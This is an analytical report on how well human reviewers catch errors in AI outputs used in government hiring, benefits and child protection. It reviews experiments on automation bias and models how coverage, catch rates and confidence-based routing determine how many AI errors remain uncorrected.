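Hiring officials also have to choose among applicants who all qualify, and a reviewer who follows a biased AI's recommendations can then discriminate without making any identifiable mistake. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States screened résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with similar qualifications. The fifth plainly did not qualify, and the researchers discarded rounds in which someone picked him. Every remaining choice therefore included two candidates from one group and one from the other.

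Each participant did one round without AI, one with balanced recommendations, one with moderately biased recommendations and one in which the AI recommended only candidates of one race. The researchers simulated the AI, but took the moderate level of bias from tests of three real language models.

For high-status jobs, participants working without AI favored white candidates 49% of the time. When the AI recommended only white candidates, participants favored them 90% of the time. When it recommended only non-white candidates, participants favored those candidates 91% of the time. When the AI was moderately biased toward white candidates, it favored them in about 74% of cases and participants did so in 75%. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced by them.

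In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson said, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." The results are bleaker than that, because people still followed the AI's recommendations about 90% of the time when it recommended candidates of only one race. But they saw only one such round, and the candidates were about equally good, so the AI's picks were defensible in that round alone. The bias would have become obvious only over many rounds.

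Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns across days or weeks. An official who sees one résumé at a time cannot tell whether the software favors one group, however carefully they read each file, so someone in the agency has to count the results for each group across many résumés.

Human involvement can still make hiring fairer than AI alone. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compared lists of candidates from a working recruitment platform. Recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than those from automatic matching, and more deliberation was associated with fairer results. The crowdworkers in the hiring experiment had about a minute per qualified résumé, a pace the researchers chose to match real screening.

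### Too much trust, selective trust and too little

Reviewers can go wrong in at least three ways, and each needs a different remedy. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. The SNAP experiment is the clearest evidence of it, because the control group shows what caseworkers would have answered on their own.

Selective adherence means following advice that fits one's prejudices and ignoring advice that does not. It would be hard to detect in an override log, because an official who does this overrides the software regularly and looks diligent. Wilson and colleagues found little sign of it. Participants followed the AI about as readily when it contradicted common racial stereotypes as when it confirmed them, and neither their stated beliefs nor their scores on a test of unconscious associations predicted their choices. But this was one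 experiment with online participants, and its analysis of this question was mostly exploratory, so it does little to rule out selective adherence among officials who handle the same kind of case for years.

The third failure is unwarranted distrust. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent evidence, so they combined the two badly. The SNAP caseworkers also ignored good advice, answering only 65% of the hard questions correctly even with a chatbot that was always right.

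The same caseworkers thus trusted the chatbot both too much and too little. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and the researchers found no significant change in agreement as the chatbot's quality varied. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, close to zero. Because the caseworkers lacked a way to distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones, telling them to be more skeptical would prevent some errors but also lead them to reject some good advice.

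### Risk scores in child protection

Laboratory participants have little at stake and usually no colleagues to consult, so evidence from working agencies is valuable even though there is little of it. The best of this evidence comes from county child protection. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a team of social workers decides whether to send an investigator. In some counties the team can see a score from 1 to 20 that predicts the child's risk of removal from home within two years.

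Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analyzed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed 207 reports. The county had randomly given some teams access to the model's risk score. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said the model put too much weight on a family's past or lacked context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision.

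The workers' limited reliance on the score could reflect unwarranted distrust or good judgment, and it is impossible to tell which from the transcripts. Even a child with the top score had only a 35% chance of removal, so workers had some reason not to treat the score as decisive. The recordings were also made soon after the tool was introduced. The workers showed no objection in principle to using it.

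*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial of 4,681 cases in another county that measured what happened to the children. Teams could consult a similar score for a randomly selected group of reported families, but were free to ignore it. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. When teams had access to the score, they sent more investigators to children who were being harmed and fewer to children in better health.

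The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Notes from the teams in the trial suggest that the score let them do less searching through family history and concentrate on what was new in the current report. They did not achieve their results by investigating more children with high scores. Someone reading transcripts for moments when a score overturned a decision would mostly miss an effect like this.

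The trial had several of the conditions for good review. Workers had information that the model lacked, above all the allegation. They knew what went into the score, discussed cases in groups of about five, and had the authority to disagree. They also kept their main task, because the county's tool did not read the report or decide what it meant. An official who receives a finished recommendation to reject an applicant is in a weaker position to review it.

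Reviewers' experience also seems to matter. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, reports that less experienced workers' decisions followed the risk scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. The two groups may differ in other ways. Still, an agency that loses its senior staff while introducing AI may lose the people most able to disagree with the AI.

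### Remedies and their results

Researchers have tried a number of ways to make reviewers better, with modest success.

| Change | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who reject an answer must enter the right one | Beck and colleagues | More missed errors but fewer false corrections; accuracy of 68%, against 66% without the requirement |
| A bonus for the most accurate 10% | Beck and colleagues | No meaningful effect |
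| Three wrong AI answers at the start | Beck and colleagues | No meaningful effect on later reviews |
| A test of unconscious racial associations before screening | Wilson and colleagues | A shift of about 13% toward candidates who did not fit the stereotype, but no significant difference in any single comparison |
| More background information about each case | Agarwal and colleagues | Better performance on average |

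People disagree less when they have to supply a correction, because disagreeing takes more work. Beck and colleagues present this first result as a problem, and it is one if the main danger is missed errors. But participants also rejected fewer correct answers, and overall accuracy was no worse. An agency that worries mainly about wrongful rejections should make it easy to overturn a rejection and could reasonably require more work to overturn an acceptance.

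The failure of the bonus suggests that a lack of motivation was not what held these reviewers back, although the bonus was only £0.75 on top of £1.95, and only a tenth of participants could win it. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes another experiment in which money barely helped. Access to AI advice cut participants' accuracy from 27% to 9% and raised their confidence from 30% to 76%. The share who said "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%, and an official who no longer feels unsure has little reason to open the résumé.

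People skeptical of AI did better in Beck and colleagues' experiment, mainly because they missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct answers. Fewer than half of the participants had taken the attitude survey. An agency could choose reviewers partly for their skepticism, but nobody has shown that training produces the same skepticism, or that it lasts after a reviewer has seen a thousand correct outputs.

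OPM's main remedy is to show the official where each finding comes from. This should help because it makes comparing the output with the source much faster. Gosciak and colleagues also recommend exact citations, but they are still studying whether these make caseworkers more accurate. Other aids that sounded equally sensible have had disappointing results. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on personnel selection in which explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect AI advice. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), participants became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

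Neither Wilson and colleagues nor Beck and colleagues tested the more direct approach of having reviewers record a decision before seeing the AI's. This would keep the recommendation from shaping their first reading of the file, but it would also give up most of the time savings, so an agency would probably use it only for a sample of cases. An agency could learn what its reviewers miss in less time by planting known errors among real cases.

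### What changes as the models improve

In the experiments on emissions tables, SNAP rules, grading and hiring, the researchers controlled what the supposed AI produced. The results are therefore about how people respond to an output, and they remain relevant as models improve. Gosciak and colleagues varied their chatbot's accuracy partly for this reason. Because the researchers chose the outputs, an agency cannot use these experiments to estimate how often a current model will be wrong about a résumé.

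Better models reduce the number of errors that reach a reviewer, which may matter more than any improvement in reviewing. They probably also change the mix of errors. Swapped digits are likely to become rare, while misapplied rules, which are harder to catch, may persist. If a tool made Beck and colleagues' three kinds of error equally often, participants would catch about 63% of them. If the tool stopped swapping digits, the same participants would catch 54% of the remaining errors.

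Scripted answers also leave out much of what a chatbot does. Participants could not ask follow-up questions, which might have exposed a weak answer or led the chatbot to defend it convincingly.

The child protection studies depend more heavily on older technology. The scores come from regression, a statistical method that weighs facts from past records and returns one number. Grimon and Mills's trial is the strongest evidence that people and algorithms can do well together, but the tool it tested produced no summaries or arguments. Agencies should be cautious about citing it to support human review of a chatbot.

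### Green's objection to oversight rules

In a 2022 article cited by Gaube and colleagues, Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can legitimize flawed tools. Such a requirement assumes that a person will catch the tool's errors. If people often cannot, the requirement makes the tool look acceptable without removing the danger. An agency can then answer criticism by pointing to the human reviewer, and whether the tool was good enough to use gets less attention. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn of an illusion of control when overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

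OPM's position on résumé screening is open to this objection, because it lets human review replace the seven minimum practices. An agency that sampled only the software's outputs, as OPM's wording allows, would not find out if its reviewers were catching only one error in five.

Grimon and Mills offer a good reply to Green, because they found that children were better off when workers had a flawed tool and were free to ignore it. Green's critics can also point out that unaided people are often poor judges, as SNAP caseworkers got half their questions wrong without a chatbot. If agencies banned every tool whose errors people sometimes miss, applicants and clients would still face the errors people make on their own.

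This reply answers a general argument for abandoning human oversight, but it does not justify a rule that assumes oversight works well. The county in the trial let researchers compare outcomes with and without the tool. Agencies that cite human review as a reason to skip other safeguards should have some comparable evidence about their own reviewers. A test on a few hundred files would be a reasonable start, and much less demanding than a trial that tracks hospital admissions.

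### When the AI does the reviewer's analysis

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, make a different objection. Writing about policing, they distinguish AI built for one task from general-purpose AI, which can summarize, assess and recommend in fluent prose. A purpose-built tool might return a risk score with a known error rate. The official adds context and decides what to make of the score rather than redoing the calculation, so the tool and the official each contribute something the other lacks.

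With general-purpose AI, they argue, this division of labor breaks down because the software produces the analysis that the official would have written. To find a mistake in it, the official must already know the right analysis or work it out, in which case the software has saved her little time. Otherwise, she cannot verify the result. Agencies therefore cannot have both the full time savings and meaningful review. Fluent explanations make mistakes even harder to catch, because a model can give a persuasive reason that had little to do with how it reached its answer.

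The argument is strongest for tasks that consist of reading and judging. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) concerns one such task, checking whether published social science results can be reproduced. As its title indicates, people with AI did no better at this than people without it. Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have evaluated it for specific policing tasks.

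Reviewers probably defer too readily to simpler tools as well. People followed the recommendations in Wilson and colleagues' experiment even though these contained no persuasive prose. But checking an answer can take much less work than producing it. If the software reports that an applicant has the required year of experience and cites the line of her résumé that shows it, an official can confirm this in seconds.

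A rejection is harder to check because, when the software reports that an applicant has no qualifying experience, there is no line to cite. The official has to read the whole résumé to be sure that nothing was missed. Review therefore takes longer for outputs that exclude an applicant than for those that help her. OPM's condition that officials consider the whole application requires this slower review, but a busy office will be most tempted to skip the reading when the software recommends a rejection.

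## How much checking a given staff can do

An official who reads the whole résumé behind every rejection will catch more mistakes than one who reads only the summary, but she will get through fewer files. An agency with a fixed number of staff therefore has to choose between reviewing each output more thoroughly and reviewing more outputs.

### Coverage and the errors that remain

Suppose software produces N outputs a year, the agency has H hours of reviewers' time, and each review takes t minutes. Coverage, s, is the share of outputs that a person reviews. It can be no higher than

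s = 60H / (Nt)

and never more than 100%. Below that ceiling, doubling the number of outputs halves coverage, and so does doubling the length of a review.

Now let e be the share of outputs that are wrong and d the catch rate. If the agency picks files for review at random, reviewers correct a share sd of the errors. The share of all outputs that stays wrong is therefore

e(1 − sd)

Reviewers also wrongly change some correct outputs. If they do this to a share f of the correct outputs they review, they add (1 − e)sf to the total. The experiment with emissions tables showed that f is not always small.

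### A hypothetical agency with 200,000 applications

A hypothetical agency uses software to screen 200,000 applications a year, and the software gets 4% of them, or 8,000, wrong. With 8,000 staff hours for review and 12 minutes per file, the agency can check 40,000 files, or 20%. If those files are chosen at random and reviewers catch 70% of the errors in them, they correct 1,120 files and leave 6,880 wrong. Reviewers never opened 6,400 of those, so even perfect reviewers would leave most of the errors in place.

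The agency could instead spend 2.4 minutes on each file and cover all of them. This does better only if the quick reviews catch more than 14% of the errors.

| Review | Coverage | Catch rate | Files left wrong | Files left wrong if reviewers also spoil 1% of the correct files they see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 12 minutes | 20% | 70% | 6,880 | 7,264 |
| 2.4 minutes | 100% | 14% | 6,880 | 8,800 |
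| 2.4 minutes | 100% | 20% | 6,400 | 8,320 |
| 2.4 minutes | 100% | 50% | 4,000 | 5,920 |

Skimming every file catches more errors than carefully reading a fifth of them if the skimmers catch more than 14% of wrong suggestions. The SNAP caseworkers caught about one in five, and at that rate skimming would leave 480 fewer errors. But hurried reviewers can also introduce errors into the 192,000 correct files. If they do so in just 1% of them, the agency ends up with more wrong files than if it had reviewed nothing.

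Review reduces the number of errors only if f is below ed/(1 − e). With these figures, the limit is about 2.9% for the careful reviews and 0.8% for skimming with a 20% catch rate. The count treats all errors alike, which is too simple for hiring. If a reviewer wrongly advances an applicant, an interview will probably follow, but a wrongly rejected applicant may not be considered again.

The agency can rely on OPM's view that screening is not high-impact only if an official considers every application in full. At 12 minutes each, that takes 40,000 hours, five times the hours this agency has. It could hire more reviewers, accept a backlog, apply the minimum practices or let its reviewers skim. Skimming is the only option that requires no upfront spending and would not show in the paperwork.

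### Queues, fatigue and rare errors

The coverage formula treats reviewer hours as if staff could use every one of them, but applications arrive unevenly, and some take much longer than others. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average wait before a review starts is

t × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that the work takes up. With 12-minute reviews, a file waits 48 minutes on average when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time. At 95% it waits nearly four hours, and at 99% nearly 20 hours. A team that shares one queue has shorter waits at the same load, but its waits also climb steeply near full use.

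A modest staff cut can therefore cause long delays. If reviewers are busy 85% of the time and 11% of them leave, the rest are busy about 95.5% of the time, and the average wait rises from 68 minutes to more than four hours. Managers need slack to keep files moving, but an agency that keeps 15% of its 8,000 hours free can review only 17% of its files at 12 minutes each.

People also change how they work when a queue builds up. KC and Terwiesch (2009), in *Impact of Workload on Service Time and Patient Safety*, found that hospital staff sped up as their load rose, but that long periods of overwork slowed them down again. Overwork was also associated with higher mortality among heart and chest surgery patients. Reviewing résumés differs from hospital work, but the finding is a reason not to treat t and d as fixed, since a backlog probably lowers both.

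The best-known evidence on fatigue in file-by-file decisions is weaker than often assumed. In *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported that Israeli parole judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by its end, and that the rate recovered after a break. Glöckner replied in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited* (2016) that much of this pattern could arise if judges avoid starting long cases just before a break, since favorable rulings take longer. Tired staff checking AI may well accept its recommendations because that is easiest, but the parole figures are a poor guide to how often this happens.

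There is better evidence that reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added test mammograms to radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is uncommon. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When half the images in a set showed cancer, radiologists reading the same cases missed 12%. The error rate of a tool that is wrong 4% of the time is much closer to the cancer rate in ordinary screening than to the 50% rate in the test set. An agency that tests its reviewers on a batch full of planted mistakes will therefore probably overestimate how many they catch on an ordinary day.

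An AI tool can also make many errors at once. As ICE rushed to hire 10,000 officers in 2025, it used an AI tool to identify recruits with law enforcement experience, who needed only four weeks of online training instead of eight weeks in person. The tool flagged anyone whose résumé included the word "officer", including compliance officers and applicants who hoped to become ICE officers. Staff noticed the mistake more than a month into the hiring surge and began reviewing résumés by hand, according to two unnamed officials quoted in NBC News' *ICE error meant some recruits were sent into field offices* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security said the mistake affected about 200 hires, who then went for full training.

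Finding a mistake like that did not require checking a large share of the résumés. If a fifth of the flags were wrong, someone who read 20 flagged résumés at random would have had about a 99% chance of finding at least one error. To correct every affected file, however, ICE did have to go back through the résumés.

### When checking uses up the time AI saves

Let g be the number of minutes AI saves on an output before anyone checks it. Checking takes an average of st minutes per output, so AI saves time only if st is less than g.

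Suppose a specialist at the hypothetical agency used to spend 15 minutes on each application, and the software now does that work. Reviewing a fifth of the applications for 12 minutes each takes an average of 2.4 minutes per application, which saves 12.6 minutes per application, or 42,000 hours a year. Reviewing every application for 12 minutes saves three minutes each, or 10,000 hours a year. If staff review every application and a proper reading of the whole application still takes 15 minutes, the agency saves nothing.

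StateChat reportedly saves users two hours a week, or six minutes per answer for an employee who asks it for 20 pieces of work a week. It is unclear whether the estimate subtracts the time users spend checking. If it does not, six minutes of checking per answer would cancel the saving. Even if it does, colleagues who later clear or correct the text may use up some of the time the author saved. Will reports that Gray Barrett, who runs AI training for the State Department's technology bureau, repeated the estimate in October 2026 and said that North Star, the department's media monitoring tool, also saves time, but gave no figure.

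Faster reviews can reduce calendar time by more than they reduce labor. Most of the 87 days that Starr gives for an average federal hire are presumably waiting, not work, so the queueing formula supports OPM's case here. If a reviewer is busy 95% of the time and software that points to the right lines cuts a review from 12 minutes to 10, the average wait falls from 228 minutes to 38. The agency saves a sixth of the labor and five sixths of the delay while keeping full coverage. But it loses that gain if it then cuts staff until everyone is busy 95% of the time again.

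### Federal applications and the staff to read them

OPM's *USA Staffing Overview* reports that job seekers submitted nearly 16 million applications in fiscal year 2024 through USA Staffing, which handles 92% of the announcements on USAJOBS. Reading each application for 12 minutes would take about 3.2 million hours. That is a year of full-time work for about 1,800 people, at 1,750 hours each.

This is a lot of reading, but not an absurd amount. USA Staffing had more than 30,000 human resources users in 2024, and an equal share of the reading would have taken each of them about 107 hours, or less than three weeks. Some of these users may log in rarely or do other work, so the figure is not a count of personnel specialists. OPM's undated page *USA Staffing* gives a figure of more than 13,000, which would mean about six weeks each. OPM may have counted differently on the two pages, so the gap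 is not evidence that human resources staff fell by half. Agencies can also use cut scores in USA Staffing to screen out some applicants before anyone reads a résumé.

At 2024 volumes, the government as a whole could probably have had a person read every application, so Rojas's claim that keeping a person in the loop is "untenable" in government does not obviously apply to federal hiring. Individual offices may be much worse off than the average, particularly when a popular vacancy draws thousands of applications in a week.

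Both sides of the calculation have changed since 2024. Agencies made about 81,000 permanent hires in 2025, compared with a usual 167,000 (Haddad 2026, *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*). Hiring has recovered from about 7,000 a month in early 2026 to between 11,000 and 13,000 a month since May. On November 9, 2026, OPM's *Federal Recruitment* page showed 13,473 open positions. Fewer vacancies should mean fewer applications, but the drop may not be proportional, because more people may compete for each job and chatbots make applying quicker. OPM does not seem to have published an application total for 2026.

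Nearly 378,000 employees left 22 large federal agencies during 2025 and about 127,000 joined, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). The agencies' combined workforce shrank by more than 11% between December 2024 and January 2026, with declines ranging from about 1% at Homeland Security to over 45% at the Education Department. OPM's *Workforce Changes* shows a net loss of 258,108 federal employees from President Trump's inauguration to September 2026, although some defense records were still missing.

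Agencies have replaced few of the people who took the deferred resignation offer, under which employees agreed to resign in return for months of paid leave. They backfilled 20,600 of those departures, according to an analysis reported in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026). OPM disputed the findings, but said the same analysis showed that about 85% of the departures had not been backfilled.

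For the hypothetical agency, losing 11% of its reviewer hours would reduce coverage from 20% to about 18% and leave about 120 more files wrong. The effect is small because its reviewers were correcting only 14% of the errors before the cut. An office that reads every file would be affected more, since it would have to let the queue grow or shorten its reviews.

The 11% average also doesn't show the losses in particular groups of reviewers. Haddad found that about 2,600 claims examiners, who decide veterans' disability claims, had left Veterans Affairs since January 2025, while the department had hired 19. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* lists human resources workers among the occupations with large numbers of departures but gives no figure for them. OPM (2026) told Congress in its budget request that the unit that runs USAJOBS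 and USA Staffing went from 685 staff to 300 between fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The unit provides systems and services to other agencies, so its losses may affect the testing of résumé-reading software more than the reading of résumés.

Staff departures can lower the catch rate as well as the hours available for review. OPM's own staff fell by 35% between December 2024 and March 2026, and GAO found that 57% of those who left had at least 11 years of service. The study of child abuse hotlines suggests that experienced staff are less easily swayed by software. If so, an agency that loses them will have weaker reviews as well as fewer hours for them.

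### When better software reduces the need for review

All these calculations hold the error rate at 4%. As models improve, e should fall, and agencies may then need less review. The formulas allow a check on this. As long as coverage is below 100%, the number of files left wrong is

e × (N − 60Hd/t)

In the example, 60Hd/t is 28,000, so reviewing 40,000 files with a 70% catch rate removes as many errors as perfectly reviewing 28,000 files would.

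If a better model halves the error rate to 2%, the same reviewers leave 3,440 files wrong instead of 6,880. Even if the agency dismissed all the reviewers, or the rare-error effect meant they caught nothing, only 4,000 files would be wrong. For an agency with limited money, buying a better model can therefore do more for applicants than hiring reviewers.

Each hour of review also finds fewer errors as the software improves. At an error rate of 4%, careful reviewers find one error in about seven hours. At 1%, they need nearly 29 hours, and they do more harm than good if they introduce errors into more than about 0.7% of the correct files they see. An agency might reasonably spend seven hours of a specialist's time to prevent one wrongful rejection but hesitate to spend 29.

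Growth in N can cancel the improvement. With the error rate at 2%, the hypothetical agency would be back to 6,880 wrong files once it processed 372,000 applications, 86% more than before. Volume would not have to double to cancel a halved error rate, because staff check a smaller share of files as volume grows. The number of AI uses in the federal inventory rose by 69% in a year. If outputs grew at that pace and the error rate halved, the agency would leave 6,200 files wrong, slightly fewer than before. If the error rate fell by only a third, it would leave about 8,270. The number of uses is a poor guide to the number of outputs, so the comparison shows only that growth in outputs could offset most or all of the benefit of a lower error rate.

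Whether growth "outruns" better software also depends on what the agency counts. An applicant's risk of a wrong result fell from 3.4% to 1.8% in the first case and to 2.4% in the second, but the number of people with a wrong result rose in the second case. Applicants care about their own risk, while the office that handles complaints and appeals has to staff for the number of people affected.

Growth matters less where users check their own output. If twice as many employees use a chatbot and each reads her own drafts, H doubles along with N. Growth matters more for software that processes files in batches or acts by itself, because its output can multiply while the number of reviewers stays the same.

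Agencies may also give better software harder work, which would raise e again. A low error rate on job titles and dates does not carry over to judgments about whether a year of experience qualifies. An agency that wants to cut back on review therefore needs a current error rate for the specific task. It can estimate one by checking 400 randomly chosen files. At 12 minutes each, this takes 80 hours, or 1% of the hypothetical agency's time. With a catch rate of 70%, the reviewers would find about 11 errors if the software is wrong 4% of the time and about three if it is wrong 1% of the time.

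## Choosing which AI outputs a person checks

The hypothetical agency has time to review 40,000 of its 200,000 applications carefully. If it picks them at random, 6,880 files will still contain errors. It can reduce that number without hiring anyone by giving reviewers the files most likely to contain errors.

Suppose it ranks the files by risk, and the riskiest 20% contain 60% of the errors, or 4,800 of 8,000. Reviewers who catch 70% of those correct 3,360, which leaves 4,640 files wrong. With random picks, the agency would have to review 120,000 files to do as well. More generally, if the reviewed files contain a share c of all the errors, the share of outputs that stays wrong is

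e(1 − cd)

If files are selected at random, c equals coverage. The ranking may also help reviewers stay alert, because 12% of the files they open contain an error, compared with 4% under random selection. Radiologists reading mammograms missed fewer cancers when cancers were more common. Errors remain in 2% of the files nobody opens.

Agencies have six main ways to choose files, and most would need to combine several.

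| Method | Input | Rule | What reaches a person | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers by consequence | The harm a wrong output could do | Review all of the top tier, a sample of the middle and little of the bottom | The outputs that matter most | Does not show which outputs are wrong |
| Review of adverse outcomes | The recommended result | Review every output that would hurt someone | Every proposed rejection | Can take more hours than the staff have |
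| Exception queue | Written rules about what looks abnormal | Hold any file that breaks a rule | Incomplete or contradictory files | Finds only problems that somebody anticipated |
| Confidence routing | The software's estimate that it is right | Review outputs below a cutoff | Uncertain outputs | Lets confident errors through |
| Second reader | A disagreement about a file | Give the file to another person | Disputed files | Misses errors that nobody disputes |
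| Automated check | The output and its source | Hold the output if a program or a second AI finds a mismatch | Mismatches | May repeat the first system's errors |

### Consequences and exceptions

M-25-21's high-impact label applies to a whole use of AI, based on its consequences. An agency can also sort the outputs within one use by consequence. In hiring, this sorting depends mostly on whether the AI recommends rejecting or advancing an applicant, because later steps are less likely to correct a wrongful rejection than a mistaken advancement.

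Whether the agency can review every rejection depends on how many there are. If the software recommends rejecting 15% of applicants, reading those 30,000 files takes 6,000 of the agency's 8,000 hours. If it recommends rejecting 60%, reading them takes 24,000 hours. Software can also exclude applicants without rejecting them. Someone ranked 80th for a job with ten interviews won't get one, even though the software only gave them a score. The agency therefore has to define an adverse outcome by what happens to the applicant rather than by the output's label.

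An exception queue might hold any application that lacks a document, or one where the applicant claimed experience in the questionnaire that is missing from the AI summary. The second rule would catch the error about the hypothetical applicant's year of experience if she had claimed it. Such rules are easy to apply and to explain to an auditor. They would not have stopped ICE's tool from flagging every résumé with the word "officer", because those résumés were complete and did contain the word. Queues also tend to grow as staff add rules. If most of the held files are fine, reviewers will probably start clearing them without reading them closely, so an agency should drop rules that rarely find an error.

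### Routing by confidence

Many AI systems can attach a probability to each possible answer for a file. In selective prediction, the agency accepts the output if the highest of these probabilities is at or above a cutoff, and otherwise sends the file to a person. If staff can check 40,000 files, the agency raises the cutoff until that many fall below it.

Learning to defer also takes account of how good the person is. Let a(x) be the probability that the reviewer would be right about a file like x. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, write out the rule that makes the fewest errors:

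send file x to a person if a(x) > m(x)

Suppose the software is 70% confident in its output for each of two files. Specialists are right 85% of the time on files like the first and 60% of the time on files like the second. Selective prediction with an 80% cutoff sends both files to a person, while learning to defer sends only the first, which specialists are more likely than the software to get right. If learning to defer sends more files than specialists can check, the agency can start with those where the specialists' expected accuracy, a(x), exceeds the software's confidence, m(x), by the most.

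*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the rule to account for changes in reviewers by letting a(x) vary over time. Under the extended rule, an agency whose experienced staff have left would send fewer files to their less experienced replacements. But the agency can estimate a(x) only if it has a record of its reviewers' decisions on cases with known answers, and few agencies are likely to have one.

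The simple rule treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose the agency considers wrongly rejecting an applicant five times as bad as wrongly advancing one. It should then reject an applicant only if the chance that she qualifies is below one in six. An applicant with a 50% chance is well above that threshold, so a reviewer would have to find something quite damaging to change the result. Review is more likely to change the result for an applicant with a 17% chance, but routing by uncertainty alone would select the 50% applicant's file instead, because that prediction is much more uncertain.

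*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) compared ways of choosing cases for human review, using 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had read. The study weighted a missed disease five times as heavily as a false alarm and allowed review of 20% of cases. Compared with choosing at random, choosing by uncertainty brought about 36% more benefit, and choosing by how much a radiologist's opinion was expected to improve the decision brought 76% more. Picking the cases nearest the decision cutoff, adjusted for the weighting of errors, brought 73% more, so an agency could get most of the benefit without modeling its reviewers. When false alarms were weighted more heavily than missed disease, few readings could change a decision, and no way of choosing cases gained much. The study calculated the best decision from each reading, so its results are closer to an upper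 limit than to what busy reviewers would achieve.

### When the ranking is wrong

A calibrated system is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. If an agency reviews the 40,000 files with the lowest confidence, software that overstates its confidence for every file but keeps them in the same order does not change which files are reviewed. Overconfidence matters more when an agency reviews every file below 90% confidence, because almost none may fall below the cutoff.

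Uneven calibration makes the ranking itself less reliable. The software might give 95% confidence to both ordinary résumés and résumés with military job titles, but be right 99% of the time on the first group and 80% on the second. The ranking would then place risky and safe files side by side. For the hypothetical agency, the gain depends on how many errors still fall in the fifth of files that a person reviews.

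| How the ranking performs | Errors in the reviewed files | Errors corrected | Files left wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works as planned | 60% | 3,360 | 4,640 |
| Misses a type that makes up half of all errors | 30% | 1,680 | 6,320 |
| Confidence is unrelated to errors | 20% | 1,120 | 6,880 |
| Most errors come with high confidence | 10% | 560 | 7,440 |

The second row assumes that half the errors involve experience gained under an unfamiliar job title and that the software is highly confident about all of them. Reviewers never see those 4,000 files, whereas random selection would have let them correct 560. If such errors made up two thirds of the total, the ranking would do no better overall than random selection.

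The agency could easily fail to notice this. Its reviewers would still be correcting 1,680 files, more than they would with random picks, so the ranking would seem to work. To find out what the ranking misses, the agency has to review a random sample of the files it passed over. If the agency uses 2,000 of its 40,000 reviews this way, it would find about 28 errors if the ranking works as planned and about 49 if the ranking misses half the errors. Reviewers would make at most about 140 fewer corrections as a result, and the loss would probably be smaller because the random sample replaces the files at the bottom of the queue. Reviewers should not know which files were drawn at random, or they may read them with less care.

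Better data will not fix every ranking. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the system assigning the cases must be calibrated finely enough to find those where the person does better, which is impossible when the person relies on information the system cannot observe. For example, a specialist may know that "program aides" at one small office did analysts' work, but the file contains nothing the software could use to identify the case as one for her.

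Assigning a case to either the person or the machine can also waste information the other has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with an artificial task that has four possible answers and two clues. The machine gets one clue and the person gets the other, so neither can reliably find the answer alone, and choosing between them can do worse than combining their clues.

### Automate, assign or share

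An agency can let the software decide a case, have a person decide it alone, or have a person decide it after seeing the software's assessment. Economists at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania developed a way to choose among these options (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026).

Their method applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. The software gives a calibrated probability x that it is. V(x) is the probability that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly. The software alone would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The rule is then

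automate if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x); otherwise let a person decide

Whether to show people x depends on the shape of V. Showing x in full is best if V is convex, meaning it curves upward toward the ends. If people stop making an effort when the software looks confident, V may not be convex, and showing them only a rough signal can be better.

The economists call V a sufficient statistic because a designer needs no other information about the reviewers. V already reflects their knowledge, their biases and any drop in effort, since these all affect how often they are right. An agency can measure V by showing reviewers the software's probability on cases with known answers, and then predict how other arrangements would perform without testing each one. This assumes that reviewers respond only to the probability, and not to how the software words it or what it is based on.

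Agarwal and colleagues tested the method in 2024. In one experiment, 1,501 people recruited online each judged whether 30 factual statements were true. They could see GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true, and they were free to look things up. When that probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow GPT-4o. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the probability was 100% than when it was 50%.

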